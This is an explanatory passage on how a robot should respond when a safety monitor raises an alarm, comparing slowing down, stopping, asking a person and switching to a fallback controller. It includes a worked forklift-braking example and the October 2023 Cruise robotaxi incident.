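| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What can go wrong after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lost time | The robot may still fail, only more slowly |
| Stop | Lost time and a blocked path | The robot may stop in a dangerous place or posture |
| Ask a person | Someone's time and attention | The person may answer late or wrongly |
| Use a fallback controller | Lower performance | The fallback may share the policy's blind spot |

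Slowing down is a good response to a moderate risk because it gives the robot time to collect more evidence. For example, a crossing that is unclear at 20 metres may be obvious at 10. But slowing down doesn't help if the policy never responds to the relevant feature, and it can disrupt tasks that depend on momentum, such as jumping a gap.

Stopping is unsafe when a robot must keep acting to prevent harm. A drone that turns off its motors will fall, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall too. An arm that stops while holding a pan over a flame leaves the pan there. A mobile robot may stop on a crossing and block people and forklifts.

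A sudden stop can also endanger whoever is behind. Suppose a forklift follows 3 metres behind the warehouse robot at the same speed, 4.4 m/s, and both can brake equally hard. If the forklift's driver takes one second to react, the forklift travels 4.4 metres before it starts to slow, so it will hit the robot. Slowing gradually or pulling over would be safer.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. According to the company's recall notice, the robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) forward. The safe response depended on why the robotaxi had stopped, so a single emergency manoeuvre for every alarm would not have been enough.

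A robot moving at 4.4 m/s travels 22 metres if a person takes five seconds to answer its request for help. It therefore has to ask early, or slow down or stop while it waits.

A fallback controller can act immediately, but it needs information that the policy lacks or fails to use. If the policy misses a glass door, a fallback that uses the same depth camera may miss it too. A bumper or an ultrasonic sensor would add independent evidence. The developer also has to test the handover, because a controller that is safe when the robot starts from a standstill may not be able to take over at full speed.
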